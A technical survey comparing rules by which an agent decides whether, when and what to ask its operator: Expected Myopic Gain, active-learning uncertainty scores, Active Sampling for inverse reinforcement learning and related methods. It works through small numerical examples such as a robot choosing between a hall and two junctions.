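# When an agent should ask its operator: expected gain compared with active learning, interactive reinforcement learning and query-based policy learning

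## The setting in which an agent can act or ask

An agent that carries out a task step by step for a person, its operator, rarely has all the information it needs. The operator may not have stated a preference or shared a fact about the job. The agent can then act on its best guess or ask the operator a question, called a query. A guess may be wrong, and a query takes up the operator's attention, so the agent needs a query rule, which is a procedure for deciding whether to ask, when, and about what.

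In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), Cohn, Maxim and colleagues had in mind agents such as robotic vehicles, with an operator too tired or distracted to volunteer details. Under their rule, Expected Myopic Gain, the agent estimates how much an answer would raise its long-term value and asks only if the rise outweighs the burden of asking.

The same choice now comes up in office work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for one person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped to wait for an answer. Asking about everything is a poor policy when the person's attention is scarce, so the benchmark Ask2Decide, from *From Questions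 to Decisions* (2026), tests whether agents find the few missing facts that would change their decision. A solver computes exactly how much each fact could change it. No such solver exists outside a benchmark, and query rules differ mainly in what they calculate instead.

### States, actions and value

Most of the research on this problem describes the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R that attaches a number to each state or step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the agent's action in each state. Its value from state s is the reward it collects on average from there on:

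V(π, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. If the task has a fixed and known length, γ can be 1.

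An agent that knew the transitions T and the rewards R could compute its best policy without asking anything. Queries matter when the operator's true reward or the workings of the environment are partly hidden. The agent then holds a probability distribution over candidate MDPs. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), gave their agent the transitions and hid only the rewards. One of their test worlds is a 21-by-21 grid with two patches, each of which may attract or repel, and the agent starts with 2,500 equally likely reward functions. The agent scores a policy by averaging the policy's value over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Without further help, it follows the policy with the highest average. Each answer from the operator changes the probabilities, and the distribution after all the answers so far is the agent's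 posterior.

The measure in that work is policy loss, the value of the operator's policy minus the value of the agent's, both calculated with the operator's true reward. An experimenter with a simulated operator can calculate this loss, but the agent can't because it doesn't know the true reward. The agent must instead use an expected value or a substitute that is easier to compute.

### What an answer reveals

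A transition query specifies a state and an action, and the operator replies with the probabilities of the next states. A reward query specifies a state, and the operator replies with its reward. Either answer gives one entry of the MDP directly, and Cohn and colleagues replaced the agent's distribution for that entry with the operator's reply. This is mathematically convenient but hard for the operator, since few people can state transition probabilities. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, acknowledges that assuming perfect answers to such queries is "somewhat unrealistic".

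An action query asks which action the operator would take in a given state. People find this easier, but the answer is indirect evidence: it names an action, and the agent has to work back to the rewards that would make the action sensible. The 2011 paper does this with a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. For each candidate reward function r, the agent computes Q(s, a, r), the long-term value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then assumes that the operator answers a with probability proportional to

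exp(α · Q(s, a, r))

where a larger α stands for a more reliable operator. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's old probability by the probability it gave to the answer that came back, and rescales so that the total is 1. One answer can shift the agent's view of states that nobody asked about. An operator who would head north from a corner of the grid has given evidence against every candidate that puts a repelling patch just to the north.

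In a comparison query, the agent asks the operator which of two or more behaviours they prefer. Cohn's example is an agent that recommends housing in Boston and asks its client whether she prefers one listing to another. In a sequential task, the options are whole policies or stretches of behaviour, so the answer ranks them as wholes and doesn't show which step accounts for the preference.

All of these fit one scheme, in which what the agent can learn from a query depends entirely on the probability of each answer under each candidate. If the answer probabilities are the same under every candidate, no answer can change the posterior.

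Operators also supply information through demonstrations and corrections. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference example of optimal behaviour and a correction as an improved version of something the agent did. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a demonstration often covers an entire episode and a correction only a few steps. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for ambiguous requests and found that asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards.

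Methods also differ in which states the agent may ask about. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) restricts the agent to its current state, so at each decision it either acts or pauses to request a demonstration. The answer is certain to be relevant, but the method assumes that the task lets the agent pause. The agent in the 2011 paper may ask about any state, including ones it will never reach. An answer about a state the agent has not yet reached may arrive early enough to change its route, but it may also be useless because chance sends the agent elsewhere.

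Cohn and colleagues show the trade-off in a small tree-shaped world where the agent moves twice, passing through one of two middle states. If it must ask about a transition before moving, its best question is about the middle state that can lead to the larger reward. But it expects to pass through that state only half the time, and the answer would not change its first move. It therefore does better to move first and then ask about the state it reaches. In a world where the answer would change the first move, an agent that waited to ask would lose the chance to make a better first move.

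### Why this differs from ordinary labelling

A person training a spam filter labels e-mails from an existing collection. A sample of that collection is representative of what the filter will face later, and the label on one e-mail doesn't affect which e-mail comes next. An agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) has no such collection of states or representative sample, and the answer it gets in one state can affect which state comes next.

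An agent may not know which states matter. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) considers a learner that imitates an expert by asking which action to take in a given state. Standard algorithms for choosing which examples to label need the distribution of examples, here the states that the expert's policy visits. The learner could sample those states only by having the expert run the task, which takes one query per step. If the learner assumes a distribution instead, such as a uniform one, it can end up asking about the wrong states. The paper gives the example of a bicycle that has already tipped too far to save. An ordinary active learner tends to ask about such states, which wastes the expert's effort because no action can prevent the crash.

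A wrong action may be catastrophic in one state and harmless in another, as Cohn and colleagues point out. A rule that only reduces uncertainty about the policy does not account for this difference.

Mistakes compound because each action affects the next state. Suppose an imitator errs in at most a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Judah and colleagues note that over T steps, the imitator's expected total reward can fall short of the expert's by as much as εT². One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps a single mistake can spoil, since it may put the agent in states it wasn't trained on. With ε = 0.01, the loss can reach 1 out of a possible 10 in a ten-step task and 100 out of 100 in a hundred-step task, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. This is the worst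 case, and a training scheme they cite reduces the loss to the order of εT under favourable assumptions.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, say that an agent should weigh the ambiguity of the request, the severity of a wrong action and the effort a question requires of the user. These three factors are enough for their agent, which asks its questions and then commits to a single final action. An agent in an MDP must also weigh the probability that it will reach the state it would ask about.

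### Three families of method

The alternatives to the expected-gain rule come from three lines of research.

Active learning chooses which examples a person should label, so that a model can be trained with fewer labels. A common method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the model predicts with the least confidence. For an acting agent, the examples are states and the labels are the actions the operator would take in them.

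In interactive reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from its own rewards and also receives advice or feedback from a person. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the person only needs to be able to judge whether an action was correct, not know how to solve the task.

In query-based policy learning, the agent learns mainly from the operator's answers. It either learns a policy from them directly or fits a reward function to them and plans with that. To learn a policy directly, Chernova and Veloso train a classifier that maps states to actions, and the agent asks when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

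These families overlap. Judah and colleagues, for instance, use active learning for query-based policy learning. The methods can be compared by what they optimise, what they assume and where they do best.

A method's objective matters because plausible objectives can disagree. Cohn's housing agent may be highly uncertain about its client's feelings on high altitudes and could learn a great deal by asking, but in Boston the answer would not change its recommendation. The methods also differ in their assumptions. The expected-gain rule of 2011 needs a model of the environment and a prior over rewards. Judah and colleagues' method needs a simulator but no reward signal, and Chernova and Veloso's agent has neither a model nor a prior. Only tests can show where a method does best, and the result depends on the task.

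### A hall and two junctions

The methods give different answers even in a small example. A robot starts each trip in a hall, where it chooses between two actions that lead to the same place. From there it moves at random to either junction R, which it reaches rarely, or junction C, which it reaches often. At the junction it again chooses between two actions, and the trip ends.

| State | Chance of reaching it | What the robot knows | Extra value of the right action |
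|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | Both actions lead to the same place | 0 |
| Junction R | 0.05 | Each action is equally likely to be right | 10 |
| Junction C | 0.95 | One action is right with probability 0.8 | 4 |

The unknowns at R and C are independent, so there are four candidate reward functions. The favoured action at C is right under two of them, one for each possibility at R, and each of these has probability 0.4. It is wrong under the other two, which have probability 0.1 each. The agent knows the transitions.

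At the junctions the operator always answers correctly. In the hall there is no correct answer, and the operator picks each of the two actions half the time, out of habit. The exponential model above predicts the same split for two actions of equal value, whatever α is. Each query subtracts 0.5 from the total reward. The trip has a fixed length, so there is no discounting.

In the hall, the robot can ask about the hall, R or C. It can also wait until it reaches a junction and ask about that one. If it never asks, it incurs no query penalty and acts on its best guess at whichever junction it reaches.

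## The expected-gain rule

Before it leaves the hall, the robot can use Expected Myopic Gain to score each question it might ask. For each possible answer, it calculates how much better it would act after hearing that answer, then averages these improvements.

### From an answer to a gain

Suppose the robot considers asking about junction C. A wrong action scores 0 at either junction, and the right action scores 10 at R and 4 at C. The robot first finds the best policy under its current posterior. At C this policy takes the favoured action, which scores 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average, and at R either action scores 5 on average. The robot reaches R on 5% of trips and C on 95%, so a trip scores 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 3.2 = 3.29 on average.

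The robot then considers each possible answer. With probability 0.8, the operator confirms the favoured action. The robot is now certain about C, but it would have taken that action anyway, so the gain is 0. With probability 0.2, the operator names the other action. The old policy would now score 0 at C and 0.25 over the whole trip, while the new best policy scores 4 at C and 4.05 over the trip, a gain of 3.8. The expected gain is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76. Subtracting the 0.5 penalty for asking leaves a net gain of 0.26.

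The expected gain from asking about R is too small to justify the question. The robot guesses wrong at R half the time and loses 10 when it does, but only one trip in twenty goes there, so the gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25. The gain from asking about the hall is 0 because neither answer would change the robot's policy. The robot therefore asks about C.

In general, write μ for the agent's current posterior over MDPs, s for its current state, and π_μ for the policy with the highest average value under μ. Query q and answer o turn μ into a revised posterior μ′, whose best policy is π_μ′. Cohn and colleagues define the gain from that answer as

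Gain(q, o) = E_μ′[V(π_μ′, s)] − E_μ′[V(π_μ, s)]

where E_μ′ is the average over MDPs, weighted by the revised posterior. The agent doesn't know which answer it will get, but μ implies a probability for each one. The expected gain of the query is

EMG(q) = Σₒ P(o | μ, q) · Gain(q, o)

with an integral in place of the sum if the answers vary continuously. The agent picks the query with the largest EMG(q) − cost(q) and asks it only if EMG(q) > cost(q). Otherwise it follows π_μ and asks nothing.

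Both terms of the gain are calculated under the revised posterior, μ′. Suppose a robot can take a known route worth 4, or a new route worth either 10 or 2 with equal probability. The new route is worth 6 on average, so the robot plans to take it. It asks, and the operator says the new route is worth 2, so the robot switches to the known route. Under μ′ the old plan is worth 2 and the new plan 4, so the gain is 2. Subtracting the value the robot expected before it asked would give 4 − 6 = −2, even though the answer led it to the better route. The gain can never be negative when both terms use μ′, because π_μ′ is at least as good under μ′ as any other policy, including the old one.

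The two methods can give different values for a single answer, but Cohn proves that their averages over the possible answers are always equal. If the operator says 10, subtraction gives 4 and the gain formula gives 0, but both methods average to 1 over the possible answers. The revised posteriors, weighted by the chance of each answer, average to the current posterior, so the old policy's expected value is the same in both calculations. The expected gain is therefore the average value of deciding with the answer minus the value of deciding without it, which decision theorists call the expected value of information.

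### When the rule is optimal

Cohn and colleagues prove that the rule picks the best possible query if the agent can ask exactly one query while in its current state and, after the answer, commits to a policy that it never changes. Once an agent's knowledge stops changing, it can do no better than follow the policy with the highest average value under that knowledge. The current posterior also determines how likely each answer is. EMG(q) is therefore the agent's expected gain from asking q, and the best query is the one with the largest gain after costs.

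The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and "best" means best according to the agent's own posterior, so it doesn't protect against a wrong prior. Its main use is to show what "myopic" leaves out. The agent values a policy by V, which counts rewards to the end of the task, but it looks only one question ahead when it values information. Cohn and colleagues took this compromise from work by Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) on agents that learn by exploring, and extended it to questions about any part of the MDP.

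### Computing the gain

The robot's sums are easy to compute because it has four candidate reward functions and each query has two possible answers. In the 2010 work, each answer was a probability distribution, so there were infinitely many possible answers. This creates three obstacles. The average over answers usually has no exact formula. Finding the policy with the best average value over a distribution of MDPs is generally infeasible. Computing that policy's exact value is generally infeasible too.

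Cohn and colleagues estimate the average over answers by Monte Carlo sampling. The agent draws an MDP at random from its posterior, determines the answer an operator with that MDP in mind would give, computes the gain, and repeats. It also estimates a policy's value by averaging over sampled MDPs. Cohn and colleagues found that 200 samples were enough for transition queries and 500 for reward queries.

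To find the best policy, the agent averages the unknown numbers and plans in the resulting "mean" MDP. This shortcut is exact if only the rewards are unknown, because a policy's value is then a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy collects it. The policy's value under the average rewards therefore equals the average of its values. At junction C, the average rewards are 3.2 for the favoured action and 0.8 for the other, and a robot that plans with these averages makes the same choice as one that considers all four candidates.

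With unknown transitions, the shortcut is exact only if the agent can never return to a state. If it can return, the same unknown probability can enter the value more than once, for example as a square, and squaring the average probability doesn't give the average of the squares. If a probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, its average is 0.5, which squares to 0.25, but the average of the two squares is 0.34. Cohn and colleagues report that the approximation was generally good in small tests.

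When a query has only a few possible answers, as an action query does, the agent does not need to sample them. It still has to plan, because it must find a new best policy for each possible answer to every query it considers.

### Tests in two small worlds

Cohn and colleagues tested the rule in two worlds small enough to compare it with every alternative. One was the two-move tree, which has four end states. For transition queries, two end states gave rewards of 0.4 and 1.0 and the other two gave none. The other was a nine-state grid with a goal worth 1. For transition queries, the grid also had two penalty states worth −10 and −2. For reward queries, the agent knew the transitions and had to learn the rewards.

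Each experiment used 10,000 MDPs drawn from the agent's prior and treated each in turn as the true MDP. The agent received the answer that was correct in that MDP and revised its policy. The query's score was the difference in long-term reward between the new and old policies in that MDP. The results are averages over ten experiments.

The experiments compare the rule with three baselines. The random baseline asks a random question each time. The best-fixed baseline always asks the one question with the highest average result across all 10,000 MDPs. The omniscient baseline asks the best question for each MDP. No real agent could use the last two, since both rely on hindsight, but they show how much room for improvement there is.

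| Query type and world | Expected gain | Random | Best-fixed | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, tree | 0.0202 | 0.0137 | 0.0203 | 0.0473 |
| Transition, grid | 0.715 | 0.382 | 0.740 | 3.12 |
| Reward, tree | 0.0576 | 0.0530 | 0.0586 | 0.127 |
| Reward, grid | 1.23 | 0.851 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

The agent chooses sensible questions in the grid. For transition queries, it looks along the best path to the goal and asks about an action in the state where a misstep would do the most harm. For reward queries, it asks about one of the two states next to the start. It has to pass through at least one of them, and it can choose which.

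The rule nearly matches best-fixed in the tree. The gap is wider in the grid, which Cohn attributes to luck. The four actions in the critical state look identical beforehand, so the agent picks one arbitrarily, while best-fixed picks whichever did best in the sample. Cohn still concedes that the grid results are less clear evidence of optimality than the tree results.

The rule's advantage over random questions depends on the problem. For transition queries in the grid, the rule yields almost twice as much as random questions. For reward queries in the tree, a random question yields 92% as much as the rule, so the extra computation adds little.

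For the cost test to work, the predicted gains must be accurate in size as well as rank the queries correctly. Over 100 runs, the predicted gain for transition queries in the tree averaged 0.0212, and the measured gain averaged 0.0202. An agent that relied on the prediction would at most accept a query cost slightly above the actual gain.

### More information later

These results satisfy both conditions of the theorem. Cohn and colleagues then broke the conditions one at a time. First they gave the agent the answers to one or two randomly chosen queries after it had asked its own, without telling it in advance. The agent's chosen query still performed well. With two extra answers, transition queries in the grid scored 1.35 under both the expected-gain rule and best-fixed, and 1.05 under the random baseline.

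Ignoring later information did more damage to the decision whether to ask than to the choice of question. In the tree, the agent still predicted a gain of 0.0212 from its transition query, but the query added only 0.0164 when one extra answer followed and 0.0121 when two did. With a penalty of 0.015 for asking, the agent would ask in both cases, but it would lose by asking when two extra answers followed. In a more extreme case, the agent knows that it will soon get the same information without asking. The question is then worth nothing, but the formula doesn't account for that knowledge.

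Next, the agent could ask two questions. It applied the rule, heard the answer, and applied the rule again. Cohn and colleagues compared the result with the best fixed pair of questions, again chosen with hindsight. In the grid, the rule scored 1.17 against the fixed pair's 1.25 for transition queries, but 2.31 against 2.13 for reward queries. The rule can beat the best fixed pair because it uses the first answer to choose the second question. Cohn and colleagues could not compute the best adaptive plan, so the comparison doesn't show how close the rule comes to it.

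The rule can also fail badly with two questions, because some facts are useful only together. Suppose a detour is worth 4 if a bridge is open and a gate is unlocked, and −6 otherwise. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, independently, and staying on the main road is worth 0. The detour is worth −3.5 on average, so the robot stays on the road. Learning that the bridge is open raises the detour's value only to −1, so the robot stays on the road whatever the answer. The same is true of the gate, so each question alone has an expected gain of 0, and a robot that follows the rule asks neither, however small the penalty for asking. But a robot that asks about the bridge, and then about the gate if the bridge is open, takes the detour a quarter of the time and gains 1 on average, or 0.85 after a penalty of 0.1 per question.

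So a myopic agent can ask too much or too little. It overvalues a question when it would get the information without asking, and undervalues one that is useful only when followed by a second. When the agent could keep asking in the grid, each answer generally added less value than the one before, so at any given cost per question, asking beyond some point lowered the net value.

### Asking now or on arrival

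The robot in the hall gets its timing wrong in a related way. It asks about C because 0.76 is more than 0.5, but this comparison is between asking now and never asking, and omits the option of asking on arrival.

At R the gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5, because the robot is already there and the gain is no longer multiplied by the 5% chance of going there. At C the gain is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Both exceed the cost of 0.5, so a robot that waits will ask at whichever junction it reaches, for an expected net gain of 0.05 × 4.5 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.51. If it instead asks about C in the hall and asks again if it reaches R, its expected net gain is 0.26 + 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.485. The difference is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, because 5% of the time the robot asks about C and then goes to R.

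Cohn and colleagues proposed a simple fix called Ask When Impacts Next Action. Before asking, the agent checks whether any answer to its best query would change its action in the current state. If none would, it acts and then repeats the calculation in the next state. No answer about C changes the robot's action in the hall, so it moves on and gets the full 0.51.

In the nine-state grid, this heuristic raised the score for transition queries from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent did better when it waited to learn which penalty state it had ended up near. Even deciding by coin flip at each step whether to ask scored 0.750, which was better than always asking at the start. For reward queries, the score was 1.23 with or without the heuristic, and the coin flip lowered it to 1.18. The agent can use information about rewards before it sets off, so waiting can only lower its score. Cohn notes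 that the agent also updated its posterior from the moves it observed while waiting, so some of the improvement for transition queries may come from those observations.

The heuristic lets the agent ask whenever any answer, however unlikely, would change its next action. If the agent can ask without limit, it may work through a long list of remote possibilities before it acts. Cohn's remedy is to require a minimum expected gain as well, which brings back the problem of expressing the operator's effort in the same units as the task's rewards.

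Sometimes the cost test produces the right delay without any heuristic. If a question cost 0.78, the robot would wait until it reached C to ask about C, because the gain is 0.76 in the hall and 0.8 at C. At a cost of 0.5, the gain exceeds the cost in both places, so the robot asks too soon, in the hall.

### Finding a good question without trying them all

In a 21-by-21 grid with four actions per state, an agent that considers every action query has to solve 1,764 planning problems before it asks its first question, one for each of the four possible answers in each of the 441 states. Cohn and colleagues suggested considering only nearby states, or only places such as intersections where the choice of action largely determines where the agent goes next. A later hybrid method first screens the queries with a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation, then computes the expected gain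 only for those that pass.

Other research characterises the best question so that the agent can construct it directly. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied systems that show a user several products and ask which one they prefer. They proved that, under very general assumptions, the set with the highest expected value of information is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one from which the user's own pick would be worth most on average. This holds even though a good set of recommendations need not make an informative question, as *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* describes. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier analyse the same link for systems that guard against worst-case regret.

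This makes the search much cheaper. To value a set of recommendations, the agent only has to average the value of the best item in it, with no need to work out a new best decision after each answer. Each item added to the set also contributes less than it would have to a smaller set, a property called submodularity. The agent can therefore build the set greedily, adding whichever item helps most at each step. For a set of k options, the greedy result is worth at least

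1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the optimum. That is 75% for two options, and it falls towards 63% as k grows. With 500 products and sets of three, an exhaustive search takes on the order of 375 million posterior updates and the greedy one about 4,500.

Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, showed that these questions are the best of a far wider class. Take any query with k possible answers, on any subject. Some query of the form "which of these k decisions is best?" is worth at least as much. To see why, suppose the agent would take decision uⱼ after answer j. If the truth is some candidate model ω, the original query earns the agent an average over those k decisions, while asking directly which of them is best earns it the best one:

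Σⱼ P(j | ω) · V(uⱼ, ω) ≤ maxⱼ V(uⱼ, ω)

An average can't exceed the maximum, and the inequality holds for every ω, so it also holds on average over the posterior.

For the robot, the "decisions" in this result are whole policies. Checking every pair of them shows that no yes-or-no question the robot could ask in the hall, on any subject, is worth more than 0.76, which is the value of the query about junction C.

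The theorem does not extend to several questions in a row. Suppose there are four decisions, any of which might be best, and the agent can ask two questions with two possible answers each. If it starts with "is the first better than the second?", three decisions could still be best, and the agent can't always identify the best one with its remaining question. It should start by asking whether the best decision is among the first two or the last two. Cohn and colleagues prove that questions about sets of decisions like this are always enough, because n questions with k answers each can replace one question with kⁿ answers. They also point out that people would struggle to answer such questions unless the sets matched categories they already understood.

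Often the agent can't ask the ideal question. An operator may be unable to compare two complete policies, for example. Cohn gives the case of an estate agent who has time to show a client only one of two neighbourhoods. The client can't rank every home in both, but the estate agent can ask whether the client has children, since that bears on which neighbourhood suits them. Cohn's thesis turns this into a two-step method. The agent first finds the ideal query, whether or not it can ask it. It then chooses, from the queries it can ask, the one whose answer would leave it least uncertain, on average, about how the operator would have answered the ideal query. Only the first step involves planning, so a longer list of possible questions doesn't add any.

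Cohn also bounds the loss. Let H be the uncertainty that remains about the answer to the ideal query, measured as entropy with natural logarithms. The substitute's expected value of information then falls short of the ideal query's by at most

(1 − e^(−H)) · (V_max − V_min)

where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values any decision can have. If H is 0, nothing is lost. The bound is loose, however. At H = 0.5 it allows a loss of 39% of the full range of values, and the losses in Cohn's tests were much smaller than the bound allows.

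Those tests used a dataset of 506 Boston suburbs to represent housing options. The agent could recommend any of 15 options but could only ask the client to compare pairs from another set. When Cohn drew both sets at random, the two-step method chose better questions on average than every alternative except an exhaustive search.

Cohn then tested the method on a problem designed to make it fail. Two of the options the agent could recommend were very good or very bad depending on two features, and the answers to the questions it could ask gave little information about how much the client cared about those features. The ideal query was always about these two risky options, so the agent kept looking for a substitute even though no good one existed. As the questions became less informative about the two features, the method fell behind a rule that reduced uncertainty about which option was best.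 When the questions gave no information about the features, the method did no better than asking random questions. It has this weakness because its first step chooses the ideal query without considering which questions the agent can ask.

These savings don't yet carry over fully to agents that act step by step. Even the greedy search has to consider every possible decision, which in an MDP means every policy. A grid with 441 states and four actions has 4⁴⁴¹ policies, or about 10²⁶⁵. Cohn conjectured that when only the rewards are unknown, the agent could find the next policy to add by solving an optimisation problem about as hard as ordinary planning, but left this for future work.

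### What a full solution would require

A non-myopic agent would treat each query as another action and each answer as another observation. Its state would combine its position in the world with its current posterior, and it would plan over every such combination it might reach. Researchers call this planning problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP. It can also be written as a partially observable MDP whose hidden state is the true reward or the true transitions. The agent would wait when waiting is better, consider the gate when deciding whether to ask about the bridge, and place less value on questions that experience will answer without a query.

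The robot's trip is small enough to solve this way, by working backwards. Asking is the best choice at both R and C, with a net value of 4.5 at R and 0.3 at C. From these values, the robot can calculate that moving on from the hall is worth 0.51 and that no question asked there leads to more.

The calculation grows very quickly as the agent plans more queries ahead. In the 441-state grid, an agent that plans three action queries ahead must consider 1,764³ (about 5.5 billion) sequences of questions and answers before it takes a step, and find a best policy at the end of each. Cohn notes that general methods for partially observable problems often take time exponential in the number of possible observations. They also don't use the fact that a query, unlike other actions, changes what the agent knows but not the true rewards or transitions.

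## Active learning and the reduction of uncertainty

Active-learning methods avoid the repeated planning that the expected-gain rule requires. They score each question by how uncertain the agent is about something, or by how much of that uncertainty an answer would remove, and the agent asks the question with the highest score.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

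H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 split has 0.72 bits, and a certainty has 0.

### Three basic scores

In uncertainty sampling, the score can be the entropy of the prediction if the label is a category, such as an action, or the variance of the prediction if the label is a number. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) uses the variance.

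Query by committee replaces the single model with several, all of them plausible given the answers so far, and asks about the example on which they disagree most. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version for actions. If a fraction v_a of the committee considers action a optimal in a state, the state's score is

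−Σₐ v_a log₂ v_a

An agent with a posterior over rewards can form a committee by drawing reward functions from the posterior and finding the best policy for each.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from hearing the answer. If θ is the unknown quantity, such as the reward function, the information gain from query q is

IG(q) = H(θ) − Σₒ P(o | q) · H(θ | q, o)

A rearrangement gives the same number in a more convenient form:

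IG(q) = H(o | q) − E_θ[H(o | q, θ)]

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty due to the operator's randomness, which would remain even if the agent knew θ. Filstroff and colleagues note that with this form, the learner does not have to retrain its model for each possible answer.

The second term matters when the robot is in the hall, where the operator picks each action half the time out of habit. The operator's answer therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as at junction R, so uncertainty sampling may ask about a choice that has no right answer. The second term is also 1 bit in the hall, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

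*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) tests a learner that makes the same mistake. The 6-by-6 grid in the test has a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there has the same effect, so the simulated operator acts at random. The learner used an earlier rule, by Kweon and colleagues, that requests demonstrations where the operator's actions look least predictable. It therefore only requested demonstrations that started in the jail, and it learned nothing. A rule based on information gain about the reward did better than this rule, random questions and another entropy score.

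### What a pool of examples provides

Active learning usually starts with a pool of unlabelled examples, or at least a known distribution of them. Filstroff and colleagues, for instance, assume that the learner can request the missing outcomes in a set of patient records, and that the patient or group of patients who need a decision is known.

An agent in an MDP has no such pool, so it must find its questions another way. Melo and Lopes distinguish methods that take examples as they arrive from methods that "synthesise" a query from the whole state space. Chernova and Veloso's agent takes states as they arrive, so it asks about common states more often without needing to know which states are common.

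### Active Sampling

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) took the second approach in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Active Sampling, chooses which action queries to ask when the agent infers a reward function from an operator's behaviour. This problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, has no unique solution. For example, Cui and Niekum point out in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour.

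Ramachandran and Amir proposed the Bayesian version of the problem in 2007. In this method, described earlier, the operator gives answer a with probability proportional to exp(α · Q(s, a, r)), and each answer updates the probabilities of the candidate reward functions. At α = 0 the operator answers at random, and the answers approach perfection as α grows.

Under this formula, operators make fewer mistakes the more the right action is worth compared with the wrong one. Suppose the robot's operator were fallible, with α = 0.5. The right action is worth 10 more than the wrong one at R and 4 more at C, so the operator would name the right action 99.3% of the time at R and 88.1% of the time at C. If the operator rejected the favoured action at C, the probability that the other action is right would rise from 0.2 to 0.65. A second rejection would raise it to 0.93 if the operator's mistakes are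 independent, as the formula assumes.

Most problems have too many candidate reward functions to list, so the agent draws a sample from the posterior. Lopes and colleagues use a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits likely ones more often, and each step requires solving an MDP. In a grid of 100 states, the walk needed about 12,000 samples. They also propose a faster method that finds a likely reward function and samples only near it, which required solving about 70 MDPs. This method can miss a very different reward function that explains the answers equally well.

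Lopes and colleagues choose where to ask by measuring how much the best action varies across the candidate reward functions. Uncertainty about the rewards themselves is a poor guide, because an agent can be unsure of the rewards in a state and still know what to do there. In the version Cohn and colleagues later tested, the agent finds the optimal policy for each candidate r and records π_r(s, a), the probability that this policy takes action a in state s. The value is 1 if a is the only best action, 0 if it isn't a best action, and ½ if it ties with one other.

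The agent then divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins. For each bin k, it adds up the posterior probabilities of the candidates whose π_r(s, a) falls in that bin and calls the total μ_sa(k). The score of a state is the entropy of these totals, averaged over the actions:

H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μ_sa(k) log₂ μ_sa(k)

where |A| is the number of actions. The agent asks about the state with the highest score.

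For the robot, each action at R has a 50% probability of being optimal, so R scores 1 bit. At C the split is 80–20, which gives 0.72 bits. In the hall the two actions tie under every candidate, so all the probability falls into one bin and the score is 0. Active Sampling therefore avoids the useless question about the hall, but it asks about R before the robot sets off. That question has an expected gain of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5. If the robot also asked about C, the two answers would gain 1.01, or 0.01 after subtracting the total penalty of 1. Waiting to ask at the junction gains 0.51.

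Multiplying each score by the chance of reaching the state would correct this choice, since R would score 0.05 and C 0.69. The weighted scores would still not reflect how serious a mistake is. If the penalty for a wrong action at R were 1,000 instead of 10, the expected gain from asking about R would be 25, but the weighted scores would not change and the robot would still ask about C.

Lopes and colleagues first tried the method on a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, where the agent had to find the peak of a reward function, located at 0.15. After a demonstration at both ends of the line, the agent asked about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak from both sides.

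The next two experiments compared Active Sampling with random questions in larger worlds. In a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, Active Sampling reached the same error as random questions with about a third of the samples. In a 10-by-10 grid where every state had its own unrelated reward, it had no apparent advantage. An answer about one state helps with others only if their rewards are related. When any policy could be optimal, the agent has to sample every state sufficiently, so choosing the order of its questions carefully saves few samples.

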